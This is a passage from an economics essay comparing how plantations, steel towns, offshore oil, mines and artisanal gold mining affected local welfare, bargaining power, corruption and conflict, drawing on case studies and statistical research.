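All the differences except the one for sanitation are too large to attribute to chance. In 1973, households on company land were 29 percent less likely to be poor than those outside. By 2011, 27 years after the company left, the gap had closed by only 56 percent. When the researchers moved the border two kilometers in either direction and repeated the comparison, the differences disappeared, as they should if the company was the cause. In satellite images, the former plantations are also about 21 percent brighter at night.

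The most likely reason is the company's spending on services. Between 1947 and 1963, its schools spent 23 percent more per pupil than government schools did. Around 1910, its hospitals spent more than twice as much per patient on its own employees as on other patients. The government spent about as much per person in plantation municipalities as in other rural ones, so government spending does not explain the difference.

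According to its reports, the company spent so much because workers kept leaving, many of them for the coffee harvest, when highland farms paid well. One manager estimated in the early 1920s that laborers in his division stayed less than two months on average. The 1925 report recommended gardens, schools and entertainment for workers' families, since workers who settled with their families would be more likely to stay.

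If that explanation is right, the company should have offered more where workers had better alternatives (a better fallback, in the bargaining formula). Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten could not check this directly because the spending records are not detailed enough. Instead, they compared poverty after the company had gone across plantation districts nearer to and farther from land suited to coffee. Each extra percentage point on their measure of coffee alternatives in 1973 was associated with a 2.8-point lower chance of being poor in 2000 and 2011. The draft describes this result as suggestive, which seems fair, since places near good coffee land might have prospered for other reasons. In the published paper, Méndez and Van Patten conclude that the company invested more where workers were more mobile.

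The draft also uses an economic model to estimate that the company raised Costa Rica's overall welfare by 2.9 percent, but would have lowered it by 6 percent if workers had been half as mobile. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but in the model, making it harder for workers to leave is enough by itself to turn the gain into a loss.

The 2000 and 2011 censuses provide some direct evidence for this. Black Costa Ricans, who lived mostly near the Caribbean, had faced restrictions on moving to the Pacific coast. In the *Supplement to “Multinationals, Monopsony, and Local Development”* (2022), Méndez and Van Patten find that households on former company land had about 0.21 fewer unmet needs than neighbors just outside it if no member was Black, but only about 0.04 fewer if one was.

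Workers got these services with little help from unions. The main union on the Pacific side had 104 members in 1952. A strike there in 1953 collapsed without winning anything, and another in 1955 won small concessions, mostly on housing. The company decided what to build and who could use it, and in 1984 it chose to leave. Banana workers could influence those decisions mainly through individual threats to quit.

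### Smoke over Gary and East Chicago

U.S. Steel began building Gary, Indiana, in 1906. Neighboring East Chicago also depended on steel, but several companies ran its mills. Crenson (1971), in *The un-politics of air pollution*, asked why East Chicago passed a law against air pollution in 1949 while Gary waited until 1962, although both cities had heavily polluted air.

Crenson found that U.S. Steel mostly stayed out of the argument over air pollution in Gary and avoided taking a clear position. Local politicians and campaigners tried to guess what the company would accept, and for years that was enough to keep the issue off the agenda without an open fight. When the city did act, they wrote the law with the company's likely reaction in mind. Interviews with leaders in 51 American cities also suggested that air pollution was less likely to become a political issue where people thought industry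 was powerful.

It is hard to prove why something did not happen. Gary's residents may have understood the smoke and still preferred the jobs. Gary also had a stronger party organization than East Chicago, which alone could have kept new issues out of politics. But dependence on steel can't explain the difference, since both cities depended on it. Unlike Gary, a city with several steelmakers could expect to keep some of its mills whatever one company decided.

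A strong union did not make up for this. U.S. Steel had recognized the steelworkers' union in 1937, and in 1959 its members in Gary joined a national strike that lasted 116 days. They could stop the mill to get better pay, but the city had no air pollution law until 1962. Gary's dependence on the mill has also outlasted much of its prosperity. *Steel Mills Can Steal From the Least Powerful*, an opinion piece from the Sierra Club, a campaign group, argues that people in Gary, where the poverty rate is more than double the national one, still have to choose between their health and a job.

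### Who could leave

A firm's need for workers helped individual workers more reliably than it helped their towns, because only the workers could move. A banana worker could leave to pick coffee, so United Fruit had to offer him a school for his children. Gary's council had to worry about what would happen to the city's houses, shops and taxes if the mill closed. A second large employer helped both by giving workers another place to work and making the town less afraid of losing the first employer.

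Employers who had influence over the government could make it harder for workers to leave. *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages*, by Dippel, Greif and Trefler, covers 14 sugar islands in the British West Indies from the end of slavery in 1838 to 1913. Planters needed many workers, but former slaves could avoid the plantations by farming small plots they did not own. The planters lobbied for laws to evict and jail these squatters. On islands where the planters later lost power, fewer people went to jail and wages rose.

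Employers could also reduce the number of workers they needed. Rubens studied Illinois coal mines in the late nineteenth century, when coal-cutting machines were spreading. He estimates that a large increase in employers' bargaining power (one standard deviation) would have raised the use of the machines by 21 percent and cut coal output by 21 percent. An employer who can hold wages down keeps more of the gain from a machine and so has more reason to buy one. If so, machines are more likely to take over part of the work of those with little bargaining power, who then lose what power they have.

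## Case studies of offshore oil and remote mines

Illinois coal operators could reduce their need for local workers by buying cutting machines, but companies that run offshore oilfields and remote modern mines need few local workers from the day production starts. Some governments and communities near such projects have still collected large sums. Others have received very little, or have had no say over how officials spent the money. Local employment was low in nearly all of these places, so comparing them can show what else gave people influence over the industry.

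### Oil off the coasts of Angola and Equatorial Guinea

According to Ferguson's *Seeing Like an Oil Company* (2005), neither the oil nor most of the money it earned came ashore in Angola. The country was then producing about a million barrels a day. The companies imported almost all their equipment and relied on foreign crews with short contracts. In Cabinda province, these crews lived in Malongo, a gated compound still surrounded by land mines from the civil war of 1975 to 2002. Helicopters took them between the compound and the airport, so they did not have to pass through the town.

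Angola's government received about $5 billion a year from this oil, or roughly $14 a barrel. A barrel sold for $25 to $40 at the time, so the government was probably collecting more than a third of the oil's value. Yet Angola ranked 161st of 173 countries on the United Nations Human Development Index, and Angolans had almost no way to find out where the money went or to penalize the people who spent it.

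Ferguson contrasts Angola with Zambia's copper towns in the 1950s and 1960s. Zambia's mines needed about a hundred thousand workers. The companies built them houses, schools, hospitals and cinemas, and the workers formed a union that the government could not ignore. When the copper industry declined from the mid-1970s, supporters of privatization blamed the high wages and social services for its inefficiency. Ferguson argues that newer African mines are more like oil platforms than like these towns.

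He also observes that investors did not seem to mind disorder. An OECD study found that the five African countries receiving the most foreign investment in 1994–96, including Angola and Equatorial Guinea, were all in its riskiest category. Dick Cheney, then head of the oil-services company Halliburton, told a trade association in 1998, "You've got to go where the oil is." A company with its own guards, generators and airstrip can operate without a working state, so it has little reason to press for one.

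After the war, oil money let Angola's government rebuild the country without accepting most of the conditions that foreign donors usually set. Schubert (2022) argues in *Disrupted dreams of development* that the 2014 fall in oil prices exposed the limits of this recovery. Angolan taxpayers had never had much influence over the government, and foreign donors had lost much of theirs.

Keeping the oil industry apart from the rest of Equatorial Guinea took constant work. *The Licit Life of Capitalism* (Appel 2019) draws on fourteen months of fieldwork in and around the industry. One trip offshore began at a company's compound in the city of Bata, where a driver electronically recorded each person leaving. A company bus took the passengers to the company's private wing of the airport, and they flew on by helicopter. A moored ship stored the rig's oil, and a tanker collected a million barrels every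 ten days. Many of the managers Appel got to know in the capital, Malabo, were Texans.

Appel's main point is that managers worked every day to make oil production seem detached from the people nearby, since its offshore location alone did not separate it from the country. *Futures, oil and the making of modularity in Equatorial Guinea*, the dissertation behind the book, describes offshore oil as modular, meaning that the industry repeats the same bundle of technology, contracts and politics wherever it finds enough oil. Distance also helped companies avoid blame. By the mid-1990s, Shell's conflicts in neighboring Nigeria had shown how damaging it could be for an oil company when the public held it responsible for the region around its wells.

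The companies were closely involved in the country's politics. When they found oil, the authoritarian government of President Teodoro Obiang was close to collapse. Appel writes that it was ready to accept almost any terms in exchange for support, and that some contracts overrode the country's sovereignty. According to LSE's *Book Review* (2020), the companies and Obiang's government were so closely aligned that it was hard to tell where the state's authority ended and the companies' began. The government owned the oil, but it negotiated from a weak position and answered to few of its own people.

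### Why Oman spent its oil money differently

Oil needs few workers everywhere, so employment cannot explain why some oil states look after their people. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog 2023) compares child deaths in Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person per year from natural resources from 1995 to 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, compared with a Middle East average of 32. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109, still above the sub-Saharan African average of 89.

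The comparison is somewhat unfair to Equatorial Guinea. Oman began exporting oil in 1967, almost three decades before American companies made large discoveries in Equatorial Guinea, so it had much longer to build clinics. But after some fifteen years of oil, child mortality in Equatorial Guinea was still higher than in a region with many poorer countries, so the late start can be only part of the explanation.

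Eibl and Hertog assume that rulers want to stay in power and, as long as they are safe, to keep the money. Schools and clinics bring an oil ruler little extra revenue, and educated citizens may organize against him. But if an organized movement with popular support wants to take over the central government, he has reason to give up some of the money to avoid losing all of it. Oil also makes this easier, because a ruler with enough of it can pay both soldiers and nurses, while one who depends on taxes may have to choose.

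Oman had such a movement in its southern region, Dhofar, where a rebellion broke out in the mid-1960s. The rebellion's leaders soon turned to Marxism and set out to overthrow the monarchies of the Gulf. Sultan Qaboos, who deposed his father in 1970, fought the rebels with British and Iranian help and rapidly expanded public services. Obiang faced no comparable mass movement.

Two countries can't establish a general rule, so Eibl and Hertog also compared oil states around the world that faced such movements with oil states that did not. In the 15 years after a threat began, secondary school enrollment was 15 percentage points higher in the threatened states, and inequality in health care and education fell. The results for primary schooling were mixed. The benefit seemed to appear only in oil-rich countries, and only where rebels wanted to take over the government. Separatist rebellions had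 no such effect, which fits Eibl and Hertog's view that governments treat separatism as a military problem and may punish a breakaway region by withdrawing services. Countries where people manage to organize against a ruler may also differ in other ways that help schools, and the method can't completely rule this out.

The Intelligence Curse, a set of online essays about AI and the resource curse, raises the objection that a government can withdraw benefits once it no longer fears revolt. Eibl and Hertog expect this to be difficult, because cutting a popular program gives opponents a cause to rally around. Oman's record supports them, since child deaths kept falling for decades after the rebellion ended in the mid-1970s. But Omanis got clinics without a vote on who governed them. People also can't rebel every time they want better schools, and many of those who rebelled in Dhofar died.

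### Local-content rules in Ghana and the Congo

Governments often respond to low employment with local content policies. Ghana limits foreigners to 10 percent of a mining company's senior staff, and lowers the limit to 6 percent three years after commercial production starts. It also publishes a list of goods that mines must buy in Ghana. The Democratic Republic of the Congo passed a law in 2017 that reserves subcontracting for Congolese firms, with exceptions of up to six months when no local firm has the skills.

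Such rules require someone to decide who counts as local. In the four gold-mining areas that Geenen studied, a chief or a politician often made that decision. At the Twangiza mine in eastern Congo, run by the Canadian company Banro, six of the eleven domestic subcontractors supplied only labor. Members of the local elite, mostly chiefs, owned all six, which together employed about 547 people. Wages at the Congolese sites were between $100 and $200 a month, and only 3 percent of domestic subcontractors' workers had a permanent contract. Many residents believed that the owners kept much of what the mine paid for each worker.

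The contracts also made the chiefs less willing to challenge the mine. An interviewee near Banro's other mine, Namoya, said of them, "It is like your hand is already in someone's mouth." A minor chief there who had often criticized Banro was offered a contract to wash its vehicles.

Jobs were given out in much the same way. Agreements at all four mining areas gave local people preference, and at the Golden Star mine in Ghana, applicants for unskilled work needed local leaders to certify them as members of the community. A paramount chief told Geenen that chiefs had started selling the forms. In the Congo, one worker was still paying off the $100 his uncle had charged to introduce him. The people who had lost most from the mines seldom got jobs there. Banro's two mines displaced about 12,000 people who had dug for gold by hand, yet only 47 of 223 workers surveyed in the Congo had made their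 living that way before.

Ghana's government returns some of its mining royalties to the mining areas, and part of that money goes to the same leaders. Out of every $100 in royalties, $10 is returned, of which an administrative office keeps $1, the chief's office receives $2.25, the traditional council $1.80 and the elected district assembly $4.95. The sums are small, and almost half of what reaches the area goes to people the residents did not elect.

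Geenen surveyed a random sample of the subcontractors' workers and managers, but she chose the people for her in-depth interviews and focus groups herself, and people who failed to get a job have reason to blame bribery. Company staff and chiefs confirmed some of the accounts, however, and the pattern was similar in both countries. Ghana's stronger national institutions seem to have helped workers, since 65 percent of those with domestic subcontractors had permanent contracts, but local leaders still handed out jobs. When a mine offers few jobs, each one is a valuable favor, so reserving jobs for local people can strengthen whoever hands them out.

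### Shetland, the North Slope and Norway

Three places in rich democracies collected far more from oil, through different powers and at different times.

| | Shetland, Scotland | North Slope, Alaska | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Compulsory purchase of land and control of the harbor | Property tax on oil installations | Ownership of the seabed, a special profits tax and state shareholdings |
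| Timing | 1974, the year before construction of the terminal | 1972, after the oil discovery but before the pipeline | Claimed the seabed in 1963, before any discovery; added the tax in 1975, after production began |
| Money | About £81 million in "disturbance payments" by 2000, besides local property taxes and harbor charges | Roughly $350 million to $400 million a year recently | A fund worth over $1.7 trillion |
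| Local jobs | Several hundred at the terminal once it was running | Dozens of Iñupiat residents in the oilfields | About 200,000, including suppliers |

Shetland had about 17,000 people when companies found large oilfields northeast of the islands in the early 1970s. The companies needed a deep, sheltered harbor where their pipelines could come ashore, and the best site was an inlet called Sullom Voe. Speculators had already begun to buy options on the land around it. The county council asked Parliament for a special law, and the Zetland County Council Act of 1974 allowed the council to buy the land without the owners' consent, run the port, and put money into a reserve fund.

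These powers stopped companies from getting around the council by making separate deals with landowners. The companies agreed to pay the council for disturbing island life. The payments depended on the oil passing through, not on how many islanders the companies hired. Construction employed more than 6,000 people at its peak, most of them from elsewhere, and most of these jobs ended when the terminal was complete. The council put the payments into a charitable trust that has paid for care homes, sports centers and the arts, and still has investments worth hundreds of millions of pounds.

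Shetland's success was local, however, and small compared with the total value of the oil. Taxes on oil production went to the British government, which collected about £12 billion in 1984–85 alone. The islands' disturbance payments over a quarter of a century came to less than 1 percent of that amount.

The Iñupiat of northern Alaska did not own the oil that companies found at Prudhoe Bay in 1968. The state of Alaska owned the land, and in 1971 Congress settled Native claims across Alaska with money and land elsewhere. So in 1972 residents voted to form the North Slope Borough, a local government with the power to tax across an area larger than Great Britain. Oil companies sued to stop it, but the Alaska Supreme Court ruled for the borough in 1974, as construction of the pipeline to the south was starting.

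The state legislature limited how much the borough could raise from oil property for its running costs, but not how much it could raise to repay debt. The borough therefore ran up more than $1 billion of debt in the 1980s to build schools, clinics, houses and water systems in its eight villages. This spending gave residents work that the oilfields had not provided, and the borough is still their largest employer. It now collects about $50,000 a year in property tax for each of its roughly 7,500 permanent residents.

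Large revenues did not guarantee honest government in the borough. In 1989, a federal jury convicted two of its consultants of racketeering in a case about kickbacks on construction contracts. Federal prosecutors and a federal court, which did not depend on the borough's oil money, dealt with corruption that its voters and officials had failed to stop.

Norway captured oil revenue for the whole country. It claimed the seabed in 1963, and production began in 1971 at Ekofisk, the first big Norwegian field. In 1972 the government set up a state oil company, which it gave a large share in new licenses. After oil prices quadrupled in 1973–74, it added a special tax of 25 percent on top of ordinary company tax. The combined rate is now 78 percent. The tax increase fit the pattern known as the obsolescing bargain, in which a host government asks for more once investors have invested their money.

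Companies kept investing because they can deduct their costs at almost the same rate as their profits are taxed. A company that spends $100 million on a new well pays about $78 million less in tax over time, so it bears about 22 percent of the cost, and it keeps 22 percent of the profit. The state takes most of the resource rent, but a project worth building without the tax should still be worth building with it.

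Since the 1990s, Norway has put most of its oil revenue into a fund that invests abroad. The Intelligence Curse puts the fund's value at over $300,000 per Norwegian. It also quotes the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who doubts that other countries could easily copy this. When Norway found oil, it already had a stable democracy, honest officials, reliable courts and newspapers that scrutinized the government.

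Norway was also not much of an enclave. Its government pressed foreign companies to use Norwegian suppliers, and suppliers now account for most of the industry's jobs. About 7 percent of Norway's nearly three million workers depend on oil and gas in some way. Norway's experience therefore doesn't show that a country would protect its oil money as well if almost nobody worked in the industry. Shetland and the North Slope are better evidence that a place can collect revenue without many jobs.

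### Forcing a mine to stop

No enclave is completely closed. A mine has to bring in workers and machinery and send out ore, and its waste spreads beyond its fences. It depends on a government for its lease and often for its security. Each of these connections gives somebody a chance to make demands. At the Freeport copper and gold mine in Indonesian Papua, soldiers had more influence than local residents did. A 2011 estimate put the company's payments to the security forces at more than $3 million a month, and the company hired about twice as many people from the rest of Indonesia as from around the mine.

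People living around the Panguna copper mine, on the island of Bougainville, used violence. Australia, which then governed Papua New Guinea, had approved the mine in the 1960s partly to give the future country an income. Under its mining law, the state owned the minerals even though villagers owned the land by custom. In 1969, police used batons and tear gas on villagers from Rorovana who were trying to stop surveyors from marking out land for the mine's port. Production began in 1972. Over the next 17 years, the mine dumped more than a billion tonnes of waste, much of it into the river system below.

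Around independence in 1975, the national government renegotiated the agreement and obtained much better terms, but Bougainville gained little. By the company's figures, the national government received 62 percent of the cash that the mine generated up to 1989, private shareholders 33 percent, the provincial government 4 percent, and the landowners a little over 1 percent. In the late 1980s the mine employed about 3,500 people, roughly a third of them Bougainvilleans.

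In late 1988, a group under Francis Ona, a landowner who had worked for the mine, stole explosives and began blowing up the pylons that carried its power. The mine closed in May 1989 and has not reopened. Like the workers at the K3 pumping station in Iraq in 1948, a small group had halted production, and the company had no second mine on the island. The response was far worse than in Iraq. The national government sent in troops and blockaded the island, cutting off medicine. The war lasted about ten years, and estimates of the dead range from several thousand to 20,000.

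Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, conclude that transferring a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict, that transferring a small share can trigger it, and that payments to individuals prevent it more effectively than payments to local governments. Bougainville's few percent could be an example of a share small enough to trigger conflict, though the pollution and the island's old wish for independence might have led to war even with larger payments. The government's response also fits Eibl and Hertog's expectation that governments respond to separatists with military force instead of public services.

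Some of the benefits of the Bougainville conflict went to landowners elsewhere in Papua New Guinea. In 1988, as the trouble grew, the government began holding a "development forum" before approving new mines, where landowners could negotiate for royalties, contracts and jobs. At the Porgera gold mine, the first to use the forum, landowners won large payments, and quarrels followed over who counted as a landowner. Bougainville later got its own government, whose 2015 mining law lets customary owners veto a mine. By then, customary owners at Panguna had gone more than 25 years without revenue from the mine there.

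### Bargaining by contract

The Inuit of northern Canada obtained a similar veto without a war. The Nunavut Land Claims Agreement of 1993 requires anyone planning a major project on Inuit-owned land to sign a benefit agreement with the regional Inuit organization. The iron ore at Mary River, on Baffin Island, lies next to such land. In September 2013, before the mine produced any ore, the company Baffinland signed an agreement with the Qikiqtani Inuit Association, which represents about 15,000 people.

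The agreement gives the association 1.19 percent of net sales revenue and advance payments while the mine is under construction. It also covers training funds, preference for Inuit firms, and committees with equal numbers from each side. In a chapter of *Three Essays in Applied Microeconomics*, Adebayo (2020) and Eric Werker estimate what such agreements are worth compared with running the same mine without one. They compare the mine with a gold mine at Ahafo in Ghana, where the American company Newmont signed an agreement with ten towns in 2008.

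| | Mary River, Canada | Ahafo, Ghana |
|---|---|---|
| Main payment | 1.19% of net sales revenue | 1% of pre-tax profit plus $1 per ounce of gold |
| Estimated value of extra jobs | C$122 million | US$42 million |
| Estimated royalties and other payments | C$268 million | US$34 million |
| Total as a share of the mine's lifetime revenue | 2.10% | 1.08% |
| Total per resident | About C$28,000 | About US$1,500 |

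The Mary River total also includes C$32 million from contracts with Inuit firms. These figures are forecasts made when the parties signed, based on assumptions about prices, wages and how many local people the mine would have hired anyway. Baffinland later built a much smaller mine after iron ore prices collapsed, so the Canadian figures are probably too high. Profit sharing lets the Ghanaian towns gain more when the gold price rises, while a share of sales and advance payments protect the Inuit better when the company does badly.

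Both companies missed their job targets. Inuit made up 13 percent of Mary River's workforce by 2017, against a goal of 25 percent. In Ghana, Newmont's initial target was 35 percent, and the parties lowered it to 24 percent in 2014. Cash payments were much more reliable. Adebayo's model predicted that the Ahafo towns would receive $24 million between 2008 and 2016, and they received $23 million. A company can make payments from its head office, but it can't meet a hiring quota if too few local people have the skills or want to live at the mine. Yet the Ahafo negotiators cared most about jobs, and in 2017 young people protested that Newmont had not delivered them.

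The towns at Ahafo had less to bargain with than the Inuit. Ghana's president can take land for a mine over residents' objections. Newmont paid for one lawyer to help all ten towns, and interviewees said he met privately only with the chiefs and mostly translated. The Inuit had a legal right that Baffinland needed them to exercise, and their association had its own staff. When the association believed Baffinland was breaking the agreement, it went to arbitration and won C$7.3 million. By October 2018, it had put C$42 million into a fund for future generations and decided to spend only 4 percent of the principal on its programs.

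### What separates the stronger cases from the weaker ones

Legal power over the site mattered, even without ownership of the resource. Shetland's council bought the land, the law required the Inuit organization's consent, and the North Slope's residents could tax the installations. Chiefs in Ghana and the Congo also had authority over land, but neither they nor their people could use it to stop a mine. They could only cooperate or cause trouble, and companies paid them to cooperate. Who held the power also mattered. Equatorial Guinea's government owned its oil, but Obiang's position was weak, and his need for support gave the companies an advantage.

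Timing helped in two ways. Norway raised its tax after companies had invested, as the obsolescing bargain predicts. Shetland and the North Slope secured their powers before the terminal and the pipeline existed. The companies had already found oil that they could reach only by going through or near these places, so they had a great deal to lose from delay. Shetland could also credibly refuse because it had fishing, farming and knitwear to live on, so a delay would have hurt the oil companies more than the islanders.

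Older institutions may explain more than any of these factors. Shetland relied on Parliament, the North Slope on the state's highest court and the Inuit on arbitration, all of which were outside the community and could make a company comply. Angola was at war, and Equatorial Guinea was a dictatorship. But Ghana is a stable democracy, and its mining towns still got poor terms, so national institutions alone were not enough.

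Eight or so cases are too few to separate these causes, because the places with strong local rights were mostly also rich democracies with good courts. Researchers and journalists also pay more attention to extreme outcomes, such as the successes in Shetland and Norway and the failure at Panguna. Shetland, the North Slope and the Qikiqtani region have few people, so a modest share of the revenue comes to a large amount per person. All of these companies wanted oil or ore deposits that they could not move. If Baffinland could have dug the same iron ore in another country, the right to refuse would have given Inuit much less leverage.

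## Statistical studies of mines, local income and local politics

Case studies show that Shetland did well and Bougainville did badly, but not what usually happens near a mine. To find out, economists and political scientists have used surveys of thousands of households, satellite images, and records of protests and armed attacks. Most of these studies compare places near a mine with places farther away, before and after the mine opens or the price of its output changes.

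Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Suppose that average spending per person near a new mine rises from $500 to $600 a year, while spending in similar places farther away rises from $550 to $620. The $70 rise elsewhere suggests that most of the $100 rise near the mine would have happened anyway, so the estimated effect of the mine is the remaining $30.

The estimate is right only if both groups would have gained the same amount without the mine. It also leaves out benefits that reach both groups equally, such as public spending from the mine's taxes that is spread evenly across the country, because subtracting one group's gain from the other's cancels them out. These studies are therefore much better at measuring a mine's effects through jobs, purchases and local politics than its effects through the national budget.

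### A Peruvian gold mine that began to buy locally

Yanacocha, a large open-pit gold mine near the city of Cajamarca in northern Peru, relies on heavy machinery and needs few workers for its size. Around 2000, the company adopted a policy of hiring and buying more locally. Aragón and Rud (2013), in *Natural Resources and Local Communities*, used annual household surveys from 1997 to 2006 to see who benefited. When the mine's spending on local wages and supplies rose by 10 percent, real incomes in and around Cajamarca rose by about 1.7 percent. The gains reached unskilled workers outside mining, but not households farther from the city. Prices of things that can't be brought in from elsewhere, such as housing, also rose, but by less than incomes.

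The mine became less of an enclave because its managers changed where they spent money. The income figures are averages, so there could still have been favoritism of the kind Geenen found in Ghana and the Congo.

Local governments around Yanacocha also received much more mining revenue in these years, since Peru returns half of a mine's income tax to the areas where the mine operates. Aragón and Rud found no sign that this money raised household incomes. The effect of a windfall may depend on how capable the local government's staff are. *Commodity Booms* (2024) finds that large windfalls raised household income in districts whose governments employed university-educated officials.

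The gains around Cajamarca did not last. Orihuela and Gamarra-Echenique (2019), in *Fading local effects*, re-examined Yanacocha after its production had peaked and fallen. In their appendix, which covers about 22,000 households, the estimated effects on poverty during the boom and the bust are almost exactly equal in size and opposite in sign. The paper suggests that the local effects of mining may come and go with production.

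Other research on Peru has similar findings. *Poverty, Inequality, and the Local Natural Resource Curse* (2013) finds that districts with mines had higher household consumption, less poverty and higher literacy than otherwise similar districts. The advantage shrank with distance from the mine, and inequality rose in every district of a mining province, including those with no mine. In a doctoral thesis covering 2001 to 2019, Arbizu (2025) finds that wages in producing districts rose well above those elsewhere during booms, although a smaller share of people there had jobs.

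### Gold diggers and industrial mines in Burkina Faso

Burkina Faso allows a more direct comparison because two very different kinds of mine there produce gold. In artisanal mining, teams of four to eight people dig narrow shafts with hand tools. They usually give half of the ore to whoever paid to open the shaft, and newcomers can join a team or start their own shaft. Industrial mines are fenced open pits that foreign companies run with imported machinery. The world gold price roughly quadrupled between 1998 and 2014, and the government passed a mining law in 2003 that favored investors. Eight industrial mines opened between 2007 and 2014.

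Bazillier and Girard's *The Gold Digger and the Machine* (2020) combines four national surveys, taken between 1998 and 2014, with the locations of the mines to estimate how each kind of mining affected people nearby. The figures on workers and state revenue below come from the paper's 2018 draft.

| | Artisanal mining | Industrial mining |
|---|---|---|
| People working in it, 2014 | About 640,800 | 6,464 |
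| Payments to the state, as a share of declared output value, 2014 | 5% | 19% |
| Effect on consumption nearby | Up 0.12% for each 1% rise in the gold price | None detected |

*Artisanal mines*, a summary for general readers by Girard and Bazillier, puts the effect of artisanal mining at about five euro cents more consumption per person per day when the gold price is high, a 10 percent increase for people who live on about 50 cents. The money spreads because the diggers spend it nearby on ropes, pickaxes, batteries, beer and motorcycles. Some villages have also persuaded diggers to pay a levy, which has financed a water pump, a mosque and classrooms. By contrast, an industrial mine's employees sleep inside the fence, and the company imports its mills, generators and trucks.

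The evidence that artisanal mines raised consumption is stronger than the evidence that industrial mines did not. Before the gold boom, consumption near artisanal sites moved in parallel with consumption elsewhere, as the method requires, but consumption near the future industrial mines did not. In the draft's main estimate, the plausible range for an industrial mine's effect runs from an 18 percent fall in consumption to an 11 percent rise. A gain as large as the one near artisanal mines is therefore still possible, though the data give no evidence of one.

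The government also has a reason to prefer the industrial mines, which paid it €290 million in 2016. Divided equally among the population, that would be a little over €15 each, close to the €18 or so a year that people near artisanal mines gained when prices were high. Whether people actually benefit from this money depends largely on the government's willingness to pass it on. Artisanal miners pay less tax, but they receive their money at the shaft without having to persuade anyone to share it. They lose this income when an industrial mine fences off the site. In January 2015, protesters at Karma burned equipment worth €3 million to €6 million at a mine that a Canadian company was building.

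### Whether domestic owners do better

If foreign ownership is part of what makes a mine an enclave, selling the mine to a domestic firm should strengthen its ties to the area. Das, Katovich and Rexer (2025), in *Comparative Local and Multinational Advantages in the Global Mining Industry*, tested this with ownership records for 35,567 mines from 2000 to 2022, 6,170 of which had output data. They compared mines that multinationals sold to firms based in the host country with mines that kept the same owner.

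Output fell by about 8 percent when a mine went from fully multinational to fully domestic ownership. Economic activity around the mine, which Das and colleagues estimated from satellite images of lights at night, rose by 1 percent. Near domestically owned mines, farm employment was 8.5 percent lower and paid work outside farming was 5.4 percent higher. Das and colleagues think domestic firms may use more labor for the same work and buy more of their supplies nearby. Domestic firms also polluted the air slightly more. In the worst-governed countries, they produced 8 percent more than multinationals, possibly because they were better at dealing with officials.

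A government that wants domestic ownership may be choosing between more tax revenue and more local work, since royalties fall when output falls. In this data, a "local" firm can have its headquarters anywhere in the country, so a mine owned by investors in the capital may hire more people from nearby villages without giving them a say in how it operates.

### Coffee, oil and violence in Colombia

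A rise in income can reduce or increase violence, depending on whether workers receive it. Dube and Vargas (2013), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, studied Colombia's civil war, in which left-wing guerrillas fought the government and right-wing paramilitary groups. They used records of more than 21,000 attacks, clashes and other events in over 950 municipalities from 1988 to 2005. The records came from 25 newspapers and from Catholic priests in remote areas.

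World prices determined when coffee and oil areas became richer or poorer. The price of coffee fell by 68 percent between 1997 and 2003, and Dube and Vargas estimate that this caused 18 percent more guerrilla attacks in the average coffee municipality than in municipalities that grew no coffee. When the price of oil rose by 137 percent between 1998 and 2005, paramilitary attacks increased by about 14 percent more in the average oil-producing municipality than elsewhere.

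An invented example shows why the effects differ. A laborer earns $6 a day picking coffee, and an armed group offers him $5 to fight, so he stays on the farm. If the coffee price collapses and his wage drops to $4, the group's offer becomes the better one. Dube and Vargas call this the opportunity cost effect, because the main cost of fighting is the wage he gives up. A higher oil price has what they call a rapacity effect. It does little for his wage, since oil wells employ few people, but it increases the town's royalties, which armed groups can steal. The group can then offer him $8, and he leaves the farm even though it still pays $6.

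Both mechanisms appear in the data. Wages fell in coffee areas when the coffee price dropped, and municipal revenue rose in oil areas when the oil price increased. Armed groups could take that revenue in several ways. In one case, the mayors of six oil towns gave a paramilitary group control of more than half of their budgets. Thieves also drilled so many holes in the main oil pipeline that people called it "the flute".

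Oil prices could affect violence differently from coffee prices because oil is an obvious political target, rather than because it needs fewer workers. To check, Dube and Vargas repeated the analysis for six other exports. Violence fell when prices rose for sugar, bananas, palm oil and tobacco, which need many workers. It rose when coal and gold prices rose. They also considered whether coffee farmers had switched to coca, the plant used to make cocaine, but satellite images showed no extra coca planting in coffee areas.

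The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. In the 2009 draft of the paper, the same fall in coffee prices produced only 4 percent more guerrilla attacks, while the oil estimate was 13 percent, almost the same as in the final version. Colombia also had armed groups ready to recruit and steal, and in a peaceful country the same royalties might attract corrupt contractors instead.

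### Bribes and protests near African mines

Officials can take advantage of a mine even without a civil war. In *Mining and Local Corruption in Africa*, Knutsen, Kotsadam, Olsen and Wig (2017) linked the locations of about 500 industrial mines to about 90,000 answers from Afrobarometer, a public opinion survey that asks people whether they have had to pay bribes for public services. Mining companies tended to open mines in areas where bribery was less common, and people there reported paying more bribes after the mines opened.

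Comparing mining areas with other areas on a single date would therefore underestimate the damage. Knutsen and colleagues suggest that mining income gives local officials a reason and an opportunity to demand more bribes. If so, a mine weakens accountability, as mineral booms did in India, even where it makes residents somewhat richer.

Christensen (2019) found in *Concession Stands* that the probability of protests or riots roughly doubled after commercial mining began in an area, while rebel activity did not increase. Protests also became more likely when world prices for the mineral being mined rose. Christensen found little evidence that pollution, newcomers, inequality, bad government or better newspaper coverage explained the protests.

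Christensen prefers the explanation that residents don't know what the mine is worth. If neither side has any other option in the bargaining model described earlier, each should get half. A mine might be worth $40 million a year or $100 million, and only the company knows which. Either way, the company can claim that it is worth $40 million and offer the residents $20 million. Blocking the road is an expensive way for residents to find out the true value. A company that really makes $40 million has little to lose and may sit out the protest, while one that makes $100 million loses more than twice as much each day and is more likely to improve its offer.

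This would also explain why protests increase when prices rise. When the world price rises, residents have more reason to think the mine is worth $100 million, so the old offer looks worse. Christensen found that greater transparency weakened the link between prices and protests, as we would expect if residents protested partly because they lacked information.

In *This Mine Is Mine!*, Berman, Couttenier, Rohner and Thoenig (2017) studied 14 minerals across Africa between 1997 and 2010. They estimate that rising mineral prices could explain up to a quarter of the average level of violence in African countries in that period. Armed groups that captured mining areas went on to fight in more places. Christensen compared areas before and after mining began, whereas Berman and colleagues followed price changes. A new mine may therefore not attract rebels, but a high price for its output could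 still help finance existing armed groups.

### What researchers have measured

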